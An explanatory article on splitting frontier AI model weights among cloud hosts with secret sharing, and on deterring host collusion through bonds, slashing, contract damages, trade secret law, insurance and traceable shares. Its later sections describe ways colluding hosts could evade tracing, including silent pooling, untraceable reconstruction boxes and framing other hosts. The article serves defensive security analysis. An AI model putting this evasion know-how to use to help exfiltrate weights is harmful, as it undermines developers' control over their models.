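# Bonds, slashing, contracts and liability as deterrents to collusion between hosts of secret-shared AI model weights

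## What is being protected when model weights are split between hosts?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned during training. A large model has billions of them, and anyone who holds them all can run the model. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly run them on other companies' hardware, and those companies could in principle copy the weights. Secret sharing is one possible way to prevent this. The developer encodes the weights as several shares and gives one to each of several hosts, so that no host can read the weights alone. This protection lasts only as long as the hosts keep their shares apart. Cryptography cannot force them to, so the arrangement relies on financial and legal measures such as deposits, damages, prosecution and insurance.

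### Why weights sit on other companies' machines

The research organization RAND (2024) focused on securing model weights because they hold the result of everything that went into training. A rival would need data, algorithms and computing power to reproduce them. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which it may be possible to work out from the weights. The thief can also use the model without any of the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to its own service.

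A leak of model weights cannot be undone, because even if a court orders a thief to delete the file, the developer cannot confirm that every copy is gone. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. RAND also noted that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. A penalty for leaking weights therefore has to deter the leak, because paying the penalty does not restore secrecy.

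Developers accept the exposure because they cannot get enough computing power otherwise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). It rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 also from SpaceX. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors, investors and customers, and Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that these three companies might learn things about its business that would inform their own strategies. Anthropic now plans data centers of its own, but outside partners will manage those too.

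OpenAI is in much the same position. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that its models reached all three after Microsoft's exclusive license ended. OpenAI announced Google Cloud, the third, on October 21. Amazon sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models side by side and does not want to choose between them, Haranas reported in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (2026). Google can be its own host. Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* lists Gemini 4 among the models on Google's cloud.

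*CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in a chip's memory, gives the usual account of what a developer controls on a rented machine: a virtual machine (a slice of a computer set up in software), but not the chips, the cables or the neighboring machines. Someone with access to the hardware can read the weights from memory or from the connections between components without subverting any trusted software or disturbing the service, so a cloud provider that runs a whole copy of a model can leak it without anyone else's help.

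### Splitting a number

After scaling and rounding, a weight might be the whole number 42. The arithmetic is done modulo 101, which means that counting wraps around to 0 after 100. To split the weight between two hosts, the developer draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 77, and gives it to host A. Host B gets 42 − 77 = −35, which wraps around to 66. Together the hosts can recover the weight, since 77 + 66 = 143 and 143 − 101 = 42. Host B can't learn anything about the weight from 66 alone, because each possible weight corresponds to exactly one number A could hold, and the developer was equally likely to draw any of those numbers. More computing power would not help B. *SecureRouter* (2026) splits values in this way, but between a model's user and its provider rather than between two hosts.

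This is a 2-of-2 split, and it has the drawback that the model stops whenever either host goes offline. A scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 lets the developer choose both the number of hosts, n, and the threshold, t, the number of shares that is enough to rebuild the secret. For a 2-of-3 split the developer hides the weight as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and draws the slope at random. With a slope of 30 the line is 42 + 30x, and each host gets its height at one position:

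- Host 1, at x = 1, gets 72.
- Host 2, at x = 2, gets 102, which is 1 on the clock.
- Host 3, at x = 3, gets 132, which is 31 on the clock.

Two points determine a line, so hosts 1 and 2 can recover the weight together. They subtract their shares to find the slope, 1 − 72 = −71, which is 30 modulo 101. They then subtract the slope from host 1's share to get the weight, 72 − 30 = 42. One share alone reveals nothing about the weight, because every possible weight has a line that passes through that share's point. For higher thresholds, the developer uses curves instead of lines, such as a parabola for a threshold of three.

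With a 2-of-3 split, the weight can still be recovered if one host is lost, but any of three pairs of hosts can rebuild it, compared with only one pair in a 2-of-2 split. In both schemes, the developer repeats the procedure for every weight with fresh random numbers. Each share is at least as large as the model and is random noise on its own.

### Computing on shares

Hosts can run the model without reassembling the weights. A neural network mostly multiplies weights by the numbers passing through it and adds up the results. To add, each host adds its own shares, and the sums are shares of the total. To multiply, the hosts need a triple prepared in advance, three random numbers a, b and c with c = ab, which they also hold only as shares. To multiply a hidden weight x by a hidden input y, they jointly reveal the differences ε = x − a and δ = y − b. These reveal nothing about x and y because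 a and b are random and used only once. The product is then c + εb + δa + εδ, and each host can compute its own share of that sum. With x = 6, y = 7, a = 10 and b = 3, for example, ε is −4, δ is 4, and the sum is 30 − 12 + 40 − 16 = 42. Steps other than adding and multiplying need special protocols, such as those in *FuseFSS* (2026). At the end, the hosts send their shares of the answer to the user, who combines them.

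Whoever prepares the triples must also stay out of any collusion, because a host that learns the value of a can add it to the revealed ε to recover the weight. The developer is the natural choice, since it already knows the weights.

Running a model on secret-shared weights is slow. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) reports a test of a lighter protection, in which the small model Llama 3.1 8B was divided by layers so that each server could read only the layers it held. On one machine the model produced about 40 tokens (word fragments) per second. With the layers divided between two groups of servers connected over the internet, and three servers checking each step, it produced about one. That result is from 2024, and some of the slowdown came from the network and the checking, but true secret sharing adds further traffic for every multiplication. Much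 of the newer work on private inference aims to hide the user's prompt rather than the weights. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), the server holds the weights unencrypted. *FuseFSS* treats them as public by default, though its method also works with secret-shared weights.

Therefore, probably no frontier model runs from shares in late 2026, although a developer could do this without announcing it. Anthropic has built software that assigns workloads to different clouds and chips, but Forlini does not mention splitting the weights among them. Secret-shared hosting is best seen as a design that developers might adopt, with today's clouds as the most likely hosts.

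### The non-collusion assumption

Everything above depends on fewer than t hosts ever pooling their shares outside the agreed protocol. This is the non-collusion assumption. *FuseFSS* assumes "two non-colluding servers", and Shrestha and colleagues need at least one server to remain honest. Both are assumptions about how people will behave, and the cryptographic proofs don't show whether they are true. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) makes a related assumption, that a cloud provider will follow the agreed protocol, on the grounds that providers have economic and reputational incentives to comply. That may well be right, but it depends on whether those incentives outweigh the gain from cheating.

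Pooling is also unusually easy to hide. A host doesn't have to break in to get its share, because the developer handed it over. In the two-way example, host A sends the number 77 to host B, and B adds it to its own 66. Both hosts still have their shares afterwards, the model still gives correct answers, and the developer sees no failed login or altered file. The hosts can do the addition on a machine the developer doesn't know about. Proving later which hosts were responsible is a separate and difficult problem.

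Changing the shares from time to time helps a little. If the developer adds a random number to A's share and subtracts it from B's, an old share from A no longer fits a new one from B. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to models divided into readable slices. Random transformations keep altering the slices, so slices from different times do not match, and stitching them together costs about as much as training the model again. But shares or slices from the same time must match for the model to run, so hosts can defeat the precaution by agreeing to copy theirs at the same time. They can then wait years before combining the copies, so the assumption that hosts will not collude has to hold for as long as the weights are worth having.

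### Who might leak

A penalty deters only someone who expects to bear it. If a host pools its share of the weights as company policy, its management has presumably weighed the gain against the likely losses, including a forfeited deposit or a fall in the stock price. An executive acting alone may get the credit for a better in-house model while the company pays the damages, so prison and dismissal matter more. Employees cannot pay anything close to the value of frontier weights, and fining their employer deters them only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to vet its staff and monitor its machines. An intruder has signed no contract and posted no deposit. A state may order a host to surrender its share in secret and protect the host from the consequences within that country.

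Splitting the weights makes them harder to steal for the weaker of these parties. A dishonest technician now needs an accomplice at another company, and an intruder has to break into t hosts instead of one. But the leakers can be of different kinds. It is enough for one host to leak its share as company policy and for a bribed technician to leak the other host's share, perhaps without that host's management knowing.

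### The dispute over cloud executives

In November 2025, the question of whether a cloud company would take a customer's weights came up on the internet forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to the capabilities of its models. In that policy, Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against a list of attackers that included "corporate espionage teams" but excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

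Habryka reasoned that Claude ran in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers, where an espionage team with an executive's backing would have practically unlimited physical access to the machines. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights. He and the people he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied the same standard in its partners' clouds as everywhere else and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He interpreted "insider" broadly, as anyone with authorized access, citing a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that executives would approve such a theft at the current level of AI capabilities,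 and was mainly worried at this stage about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

Habryka and Karnofsky turned out to be counting different people. Habryka thought Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, because it included anyone with access to the machines. Karnofsky had meant only those with authorized access to the weights themselves, and could not explain why the policy was worded more broadly. He guessed that people with access only to the machines would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but he was not confident. Another commenter cited Amazon's Nitro system, whose design gives Amazon employees no way to access customer data. An outside security firm had examined the system and found no gaps. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic itself had published a list of protections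 that most data centers lacked.

Habryka also reproduced in the thread a side argument with the entrepreneur Max Hodak, which is more useful for understanding deterrence. Hodak thought the idea absurd because the theft would be a felony, executives would go to prison, and the damage to Microsoft's market value would far exceed any gain. Habryka agreed it was unlikely, estimating about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. But he pointed out that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests for what he thought was a smaller gain. He also gave a hypothetical in which 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stolen weights raise the chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10 percent. The expected gain is then 3 percent of the company's value, so the theft pays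 unless getting caught costs more than 30 percent of that value.

Habryka offered these figures only as guesses. They show that the two men disagree less about how bad the punishment would be than about how likely it is. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they were arguing about, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Secret sharing would change the argument more than any redefinition of "insider" could, because an executive who had a rack of servers opened would find only noise and would need a partner at a rival company to recover the weights.

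Five deterrents might keep that partner from agreeing:

- A bond is money or other assets that a host deposits in advance and loses on proof that it broke the rules.
- Slashing is the automatic confiscation of such a bond by a blockchain protocol, with no court involved.
- Contract damages are what a host owes the developer for breaking their agreement, either as a court assesses them or as a sum the parties fixed beforehand.
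- Trade secret law allows the developer to sue, and prosecutors to seek prison sentences, even where the culprit never signed a contract.
- Insurance moves some of the loss to an insurer, which then has its own reasons to check how a host looks after its share.

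## How large must a penalty be when leaks are rarely traced?

A host deciding whether to pool its share can weigh the gain against the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability that anyone imposes it. Pooling is easy to hide, so that probability may be low, in which case the penalty must be many times larger than the gain to deter pooling.

### Becker's rule

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect it to leave them better off than other uses of their time and money. Suppose the offense brings a gain G, and the offender pays a penalty F with probability p. The offender ends up with G − F with probability p and with G otherwise, so the average result is

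p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF.

A risk-neutral offender, who cares only about this average, has no reason to go ahead when pF ≥ G, so the penalty must be at least G/p. The same rule applies to Habryka's hypothetical about Microsoft.

G is what the hosts gain, which may be much more or much less than the developer loses. The probability p covers every step between the leak and the punishment. The developer has to learn of the leak, prove who caused it and collect the money. If the chances of these are 50, 20 and 50 percent, p is only 5 percent and the penalty must be 20 times the gain. A host decides based on its own estimate of those odds, which may be lower than the developer's.

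The rule also assumes that offenders keep the gain even when they pay the penalty. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, a proposal for using bonds to deter false records in supply chains, worked out both cases. If a liar who is caught also loses the gain, the bond has to exceed only (1 − p)G/p. He recommended designing for the case where the liar keeps the gain, because a counterfeit part may already be installed when the fraud is discovered. The same caution applies to weights, because a leak cannot be undone.

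| Probability of a traced and punished leak (p) | Penalty as a multiple of the gain, if hosts keep the gain | Penalty as a multiple of the gain, if punishment reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 0 | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough |

Recovering the gain halves the necessary penalty when half of leaks are traced, but barely reduces it when tracing is rare. If leaks are never traced (p = 0), the expected penalty is zero however large F is.

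### Several hosts, one leak

Suppose t hosts, each with a bond of B, pool their shares and divide a gain of G. If tracing succeeds with probability p and all t hosts then lose their bonds, the group expects to lose ptB, so each bond must be at least G/(tp) to deter them. If investigators can trace only one host, the group expects to lose pB, and each bond must be at least G/p. This holds even if the hosts don't know which of them will be caught, because each then risks its bond with probability p/t for a gain of G/t. If they do know, the others can pay the exposed host for taking the risk.

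With a gain of $1 billion, three colluding hosts and p = 0.1, the bond is $3.3 billion per host in the first case and $10 billion in the second. The developer doesn't know in advance who might collude, so every host has to post a bond. In a 3-of-5 split, the five bonds tie up about $17 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second.

Dividing the gain makes sense if the hosts sell the weights to an outsider. But weights are a file, and each host can also keep a copy for itself. Cochinescu pointed out that sharing out a single gain is the favorable case, and that when each colluder gets a full gain, the bond doesn't shrink with the number of colluders. For the same three hosts, the bonds would be:

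| | All three lose their bonds | Only one loses its bond |
|---|---|---|
| They divide a gain of $1 billion | $3.3 billion each | $10 billion each |
| Each gains $1 billion from its own copy | $10 billion each | $30 billion each |

The truth probably lies between the rows, since three companies selling the same stolen model would compete with one another.

Colluders can also cover for each other and so reduce p, which Cochinescu considered the more dangerous kind of collusion. If three hosts split one gain equally and all lose their bonds when caught, each bond needs to be only a third as large as for a single culprit. But if their cooperation also cuts p from 0.1 to 0.03, each bond must be about 11 times the total gain, more than the 10 times needed to deter a single culprit.

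### A leak that keeps paying

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, asked how large a penalty must be when the colluders sell something that keeps working. Their main example is a blockchain whose users encrypt pending transactions so that nobody can trade ahead of them. A committee holds the decryption key in shares. If enough members sell the ability to decrypt, the buyer can read the current batch of transactions and every later batch encrypted under the same key.

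They divided time into rounds. The colluders can earn v_r from access to round r, and a discount factor δ, at most 1, gives the present value of a dollar that arrives one round later. The expected penalty deters a group exactly when, for every round s in which the group could leak,

expected penalty ≥ the sum of δ^(r − s) × v_r over all rounds r that the leak opens.

The proof is short because the model allows each group only one leak. A group that plans to cheat therefore only has to choose a date, and its profit is the value of the rounds opened on that date minus the expected penalty. If the expected penalty is at least as large as that value on the most valuable date, no plan is profitable. If it is smaller than the value on any date, the group can profit by behaving honestly until that date and then leaking.

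Suppose every round is worth $1 and there is no discounting. If each round has its own key, an expected penalty of $1 is enough. If one key covers T rounds, the expected penalty must be T dollars, because a leak in the first round exposes all of them. No fixed penalty is large enough for a capability that can be reused without limit.

Lin and colleagues also analyze committees in which any t of n members can leak and all members risk the same amount. Let λ_m be the most that a group of m members can earn from one leak. Each member must then risk the largest value of λ_m/m, for m from t to n. If every group can earn the same amount, λ, the smallest group sets the requirement, and each member must risk λ/t. But suppose that in a 2-of-3 split, two hosts could earn $10 million together and three could earn $18 million by each exploiting a copy. Deterring the pair requires $5 million per host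 and deterring all three requires $6 million, so each host must risk $6 million. These amounts assume that the hosts are certain to lose them if they leak, and must be divided by p when tracing is uncertain.

Hosts may also be unable to post equal amounts. In a 2-of-3 split where any pair could earn $10 million, a $5 million deposit from each host is enough. If one host can post only $2 million, the other two must post $8 million each, and the total rises from $15 million to $18 million.

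In the researchers' worksheet, access is worth at most $50,000 per epoch (a fixed period on the blockchain) and the discount factor is 0.95. The last column below adds the actual penalty needed if tracing succeeds 40 percent of the time, the rate they used.

| How long the leaked capability works | Expected penalty needed | Actual penalty needed at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch | $50,000 | $125,000 |
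| Four epochs | About $185,494 | About $463,734 |
| Forever | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 |

Deterring permanent access requires an expected penalty of $50,000/(1 − 0.95), or $1,000,000. At a 40% tracing rate, a $500,000 fine would have an expected value of $200,000, which is enough to deter four epochs of access but only a fifth of what permanent access requires.

Those inputs are made up, but Lin and colleagues also used published profits from 196,691 attacks on Ethereum users. For a key that serves 32 blocks, the expected penalty must be about $770 if every block yields the median profit, and about $643,000 if every block yields the largest profit on record. A bond based on typical gains would therefore be too small whenever an unusually valuable opportunity came up.

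### Why weights resemble the reusable key

Once hosts have rebuilt the weights, the file works indefinitely, so in the terms of the model, one leak opens every later round. The developer can refresh the shares or replace every host, but neither step makes the stolen copy expire. A blockchain committee, by contrast, can make a stolen key useless for future transactions by encrypting them under a new one.

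The value of those rounds falls as better models appear. Suppose a stolen model is worth 1 unit in its first month and loses 10 percent of its value each month after that, and money is discounted at 1 percent a month. Its total value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9 units. Without obsolescence it would be 100. Obsolescence therefore keeps the penalty finite and can greatly reduce it, although a host that used the stolen weights to improve its own models might keep some of the benefit for longer. Obsolescence also gives hosts a reason to leak early, when the model is most valuable.

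Continued use may also expose the thief. Lin and colleagues considered leaks that produce new evidence with a constant probability h in each round of use. If the thief uses the weights indefinitely, a penalty F has an expected present value of hF/(1 − δ(1 − h)). With a 2 percent monthly chance of detection and the same 1 percent discount, this is about 67 percent of F. If the host stops after a year, the expected present value is only about 20 percent of F. Continued exposure helps the developer if the thief sells access to the model, since outsiders can then examine it. A host that uses the weights only inside its own lab may produce no evidence.

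### Leaks that nobody notices

The model assumes that a leak becomes public and that the leakers then lose their place in the protocol. That is reasonable for a committee whose members sell a working decoder and then get ejected. Both assumptions fail when hosts pool their shares silently, because the developer doesn't find out and gives the same hosts shares of its next model.

Lin and colleagues acknowledged that unidentified leakers would receive any replacement keys. If a group could keep leaking after paying a single penalty, that penalty would have to cover every later round, even if each round had its own key. They also noted that their threshold is only a minimum for data meant never to be released, because a leak can expose data from past rounds too. Hosts that kept their old shares could rebuild earlier models along with the current one.

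Repeated theft is much harder to deter when new leaks don't add to the risk of being traced, as can happen when hosts reuse a method that has already worked. Suppose that hosts pool their shares of five models in turn, gain G from each model and pay a single penalty if investigators later trace any of the leaks. If each leak has a separate 10 percent chance of being traced, the chance of tracing at least one is about 41 percent, and the penalty must be about 12G, compared with 10G for a single leak. But if the hosts use one method that investigators can either always trace or never trace, the overall chance stays at 10 percent and the penalty must be 50G.

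### Bigger penalties or better tracing

Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to make the probability of punishment, p, very small and the fine, F, very large while keeping pF the same. This saves money because police and courts are expensive, while a fine only transfers money from one party to another. He thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with low odds of capture. A developer has the same incentive, since writing a larger penalty into a contract costs less than developing a reliable way to trace leaks.

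How well a penalty deters also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A 10 percent chance of losing $10 billion and a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion have the same average loss, but the second will deter a company that dislikes risk more strongly. Becker showed that if an offender likes risk, raising the probability of punishment deters more than raising the penalty by the same percentage. He cited research from the 1960s on seven US felonies that suggested offenders did like risk. That is weak evidence about cloud companies, although an executive who is about to lose the job anyway may also welcome a gamble.

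Becker also mentioned that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe. Raising F would then lower p, so the expected penalty might not rise.

### Punishing the wrong host

Tracing can also point to a host that did nothing wrong. Let q be the probability that an honest host pays the penalty. Honesty then costs it qF on average, while leaking brings G − pF. Leaking doesn't pay if

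G − pF ≤ −qF, which means (p − q)F ≥ G.

So the penalty has to be at least G/(p − q), and only the difference between the two probabilities deters. An honest host will also want at least qF on top of its normal fee before it agrees to take part. With p = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Probability of punishing an honest host (q) | Penalty needed | Extra payment to each host |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10G | 0 |
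| 0.01 | 11.1G | 0.11G |
| 0.05 | 20G | G |
| 0.09 | 100G | 9G |
| 0.1 | No penalty is enough | Not applicable |

In the third row, the developer has to pay each honest host as much as the theft would have earned. The extra payment depends only on the ratio of q to p, so the developer can afford tracing that succeeds just 1 percent of the time if mistakes are far rarer than that. A risk-averse host would demand more than the table shows.

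Punishing all hosts after any leak would avoid the need to identify the culprits, but q would then depend on what the other hosts do. A host that expected the others to leak would expect to lose its bond either way, so the bond would not deter it from joining them.

Cochinescu chose to keep q close to zero. In his system, companies sign every claim they make about a shipment, and a company automatically loses its bond only if its own signed claims contradict each other. When two companies contradict each other, the system records the conflict and leaves people to decide who is to blame. He rejected the simpler rule of blaming whoever wrote last because it would punish an honest company for correcting someone else's lie. His tests on a single machine produced no false accusations, though they did not include opponents who adapted to the system.

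This caution lowers p, since much misconduct never produces a self-contradiction. Hosts that pool shares in private, for example, sign nothing. Cochinescu noted that a thief who steals a company's signing key can also get that company punished. A host could similarly be punished if an intruder copied its share. That host is innocent if the penalty is meant only for collusion, but may not be if it is also meant for carelessness.

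### Hosts that cannot pay

A penalty larger than everything the host owns deters no more than taking everything it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm and will treat the liability as if it were $30,000. If a host has assets A and a leak is traced with probability p, no penalty can deter the host unless pA is at least its gain. A host worth $2 billion that stands to gain $500 million is deterred only if tracing succeeds at least a quarter of the time, whatever penalty the contract sets. This limit hardly matters for one of the largest cloud companies, unless a subsidiary with little money of its own holds the share.

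Shavell was writing about accidents, but the same limit applies to deliberate leaks. The remedies he discussed include making a parent company liable for its subsidiary and requiring a minimum level of assets. A bond works much like a minimum asset requirement, except that the host cannot spend the money in the meantime. But such requirements can keep out parties with few assets that would have behaved well, as Shavell (2005) also noted in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. For secret-shared weights, this might leave only the large cloud companies, which are often the developer's competitors.

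Hosts could also be required to carry insurance. This makes them more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take and adjust the premium, but it can make them less careful otherwise.

Shavell also found that parties with limited assets respond better to a negligence rule, under which they owe nothing if they took proper care, than to a rule that makes them pay for any harm they cause. Proper care removes their liability entirely under the negligence rule but only makes it less likely under the other. A developer could therefore penalize hosts for lapses such as unlogged access to the machines, which an auditor can find without tracing any leak. This would help more against careless hosts than against colluding ones.

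### When the firm pays and an employee gains

An employee who sells a share has even less to lose than a small company. *The optimal level of corporate liability* (1997) describes one remedy, which is to pay staff above the market rate so that they fear losing their jobs. A technician who earns $500,000 a year, could earn $300,000 elsewhere and expects to stay for ten years would lose $2 million, before discounting, if dismissed. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent, a bribe of more than $200,000 is worth taking. To outweigh a bribe of $10 million, the job would have to be worth $100 million more than the alternative.

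Prison can close some of this gap because it doesn't depend on what the employee owns. Becker counted the cost of a prison term as lost earnings plus the value a person places on freedom, so the same term costs a well-paid executive more than a junior technician. That cost must still be multiplied by p, so an executive who would give up $200 million to avoid prison expects to lose $20 million at p = 0.1. The executive may also have left the company with a bonus long before anyone traces the leak.

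How much a host spends on vetting and supervision also depends on p. Suppose a host faces a $10 billion penalty and a 10 percent chance of having to pay it if one of its employees leaks its share. Security measures that cut the yearly risk of such a leak from 2 percent to 1 percent are then worth $10 million a year to the host. If the chance of having to pay is only 1 percent, they are worth $1 million a year. The host also has a reason not to investigate its own staff closely, because any evidence it finds makes it more likely to have to pay.

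## Can a leak be traced to the hosts that caused it?

Penalizing hosts for pooling their shares requires proof of who caused the leak, strong enough to satisfy a court or a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that can confiscate a bond). Ordinary shares provide no such proof. Since 2021, cryptographers have designed shares and keys that can be used to prove who sold them, but these designs don't help once enough hosts have pooled their shares and rebuilt the weights. Marks in the weights can help if different hosts hold differently marked copies.

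### Why ordinary shares prove nothing

In the earlier 2-of-3 split of the weight 42, hosts 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 72, 1 and 31. Every pair of hosts rebuilds 42, so the leaked number carries no information about which pair leaked it.

Leaked shares are not much better as evidence. Once hosts 1 and 2 have pooled their shares, they know the whole line, 42 + 30x, and can work out that host 3 holds 31. If there were a fourth host at x = 4, they could also work out that it holds 61, then sell 31 and 61 so that the evidence would point to hosts 3 and 4. Boneh, Partap and Rotem described this kind of framing for parties that hold shares of a decryption key in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*. They added that sophisticated colluders would combine their shares into a key or program that doesn't point to anyone, and sell that instead.

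The developer could frame a host too. It created the shares, so it can produce host 3's share at any time and claim to have bought it from a criminal. Torus, a network that stores cryptographic keys for its users, ran into this problem in a draft specification. If users dealt the shares themselves, the network could not slash anyone, because no proof could distinguish a leak by the host from a leak by the user. Torus proposed that the parties generate each key jointly, so the user never sees the hosts' shares.

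A developer can't fully copy that solution because it already knows the weights. Even if the hosts re-randomized their shares after receiving them, the weight and any one share would determine the line, so the developer and one cooperative host could work out all the other shares. A host is safe from framing only if its share contains something that the line doesn't determine.

### Shares that can incriminate the seller

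In 2021, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagined a buyer who advertises for shares and pays each host $100. The buyer provides a program that scrambles a share so that nobody can link it to its host, and a second program, the reconstruction box, that turns enough scrambled shares into the secret. A host that sees no risk of proof has no reason to refuse. The researchers designed shares that carry a risk for the seller whatever programs the buyer writes:

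1. The dealer (here, the developer) splits the secret into ordinary shares and writes each share in bits. For each bit position it also draws a random string R, which it distributes among the hosts in shares.
2. The dealer and each host run a protocol that gives the host a random string L for every bit of its share. Multiplying L and R place by place and adding the results modulo 2 gives the bit. If L is 0110 and R is 1011, for example, only the third place has a 1 in both, so the bit is 1.
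3. The dealer never sees L. It receives only the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute from L but infeasible to reverse.
4. After a leak, the tracer keeps one host's scrambled share fixed and generates new shares for the others, which lets it set R to any string it likes. It runs the reconstruction box many times and works out L from the answers. Setting R to 1000, for instance, gives information about the first bit of L.
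5. A judge applies the one-way function to L and checks that the result matches the value the dealer received at the start.

Only the host had L, so a match shows that the leak came from that host's share. The dealer can't fake a match, even with the help of every other host.

The tracer needs the buyer's two programs and the scrambled shares. Goyal and colleagues suggested that the developer might get these if the buyer was the developer's agent, resold them, or was arrested. Tracing can still fail, especially if the box is unreliable. The length of the shares also grows with the square of the secret's length, so a 128-bit key needs shares of more than 16,000 bits.

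In 2024, Boneh, Partap and Rotem described a more efficient method in *Traceable Secret Sharing* that leaves Shamir's scheme almost unchanged. The dealer puts each host at a secret random position on the line, instead of at 1, 2 or 3. Each share consists of a position and a height, so it is only twice as long as the secret. In their model, fewer than t hosts build a reconstruction box that contains their shares and outputs the secret when the buyer adds enough other shares. The tracer has to be able to run the box but doesn't need to see inside it.

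Suppose that a host at position 8 on the line 42 + 30x sells such a box. Its height is 282, which is 80 modulo 101. The box accepts one more share, draws the line through both points and returns the height at which that line crosses the vertical axis. The tracer tries two made-up shares at position 7:

- With a height of 10, the box returns 25.
- With a height of 11, the box returns 33.

Raising the input by 1 raised the output by 8. If the hidden position is a, this increase must equal a/(a − 7), so a is 8, which identifies the host. A real scheme uses a far larger range than 101, to make guessing a position infeasible. With several colluders, the tracer makes more queries and obtains a polynomial whose roots are their positions. Error-correcting methods can handle a box that sometimes gives wrong outputs.

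The tracer starts with only a one-way function of each host's position, so that it can't frame honest hosts. If it can later present a position itself, it must have got that position from the box. But the dealer chose the positions and could still frame any host, so a developer that used this scheme would have to let someone the hosts trust deal the shares.

*Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness by letting each host choose part of its own share. The dealer and the other hosts see only a commitment, a value that fixes the host's choice without revealing it. Hosts can also check that the dealer gave them valid shares.

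Baghery and colleagues also noticed that the tracing method in the example fails if the box destroys itself after one query. A second scheme by Boneh and colleagues, based on planes instead of curves, needs only one successful query. Baghery and colleagues relied instead on the buyer. They argued that a buyer would refuse any share it could not check for validity, and that this check would also establish the share's origin. That is plausible for a key that works only in software that performs the check, but much less convincing for weights, because the buyer can just run the model to see whether it works.

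Researchers have kept finding boxes that defeat tracing. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a box that checks its inputs against a public record of genuine shares and rejects the tracer's made-up ones. The paper's scheme counters this by putting dummy shares in the record from the start, and its prototype traced leaks among 32 to 256 parties in 0.23 to 78 seconds. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows how easily one can build boxes that escape the earlier schemes' guarantees, and presents stronger schemes. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for boxes that remember previous queries.

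Under any of these schemes, t hosts can pool their shares, rebuild the secret and sell it directly. Boneh and colleagues noted that this hides the hosts' identities perfectly. Traceable shares could still deter a technician from selling one host's share to a broker, since the broker might work for the developer.

### Tracing a decoder

Threshold traitor tracing can catch groups of t or more because it protects something different, the ability to decrypt messages as they arrive. The hosts hold shares of a key that decrypts these messages, which could be the encrypted blockchain transactions that Lin and colleagues studied. Colluders who want to sell this ability have to build a decoder, a program that contains material from their key shares and decrypts any message. Boneh and colleagues' paper on threshold decryption shows how to identify at least one colluder by running the decoder on specially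 prepared messages.

Bhattacharyya, Bormet and colleagues explain the tracing mechanism in *CCA-Secure Traceable Threshold (ID-based) Encryption and Application*. Each host receives either a left or a right key for each of many slots. An encrypted message uses one slot and has a left half and a right half. Any t hosts can decrypt it, whatever mixture of left and right keys they have. To test a slot, the tracer replaces the right half of a message with garbage. If all the colluders have left keys for that slot, their decoder can't detect the change and works as usual, so the tracer records L. If the decoder fails, at least one colluder has a right key, and the tracer records R.

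Suppose that any two of three hosts can decrypt, and that their keys for three slots are:

- Host A: LLR
- Host B: LRL
- Host C: RLL

If the tracer's tests give LLR, hosts B and C can't have built the decoder by themselves, because both have a left key for the third slot and the third test would have given L. So if two or more hosts built it, host A was one of them. A result of LLL would fit any pair, so real schemes use much longer codes that make such ambiguity very unlikely.

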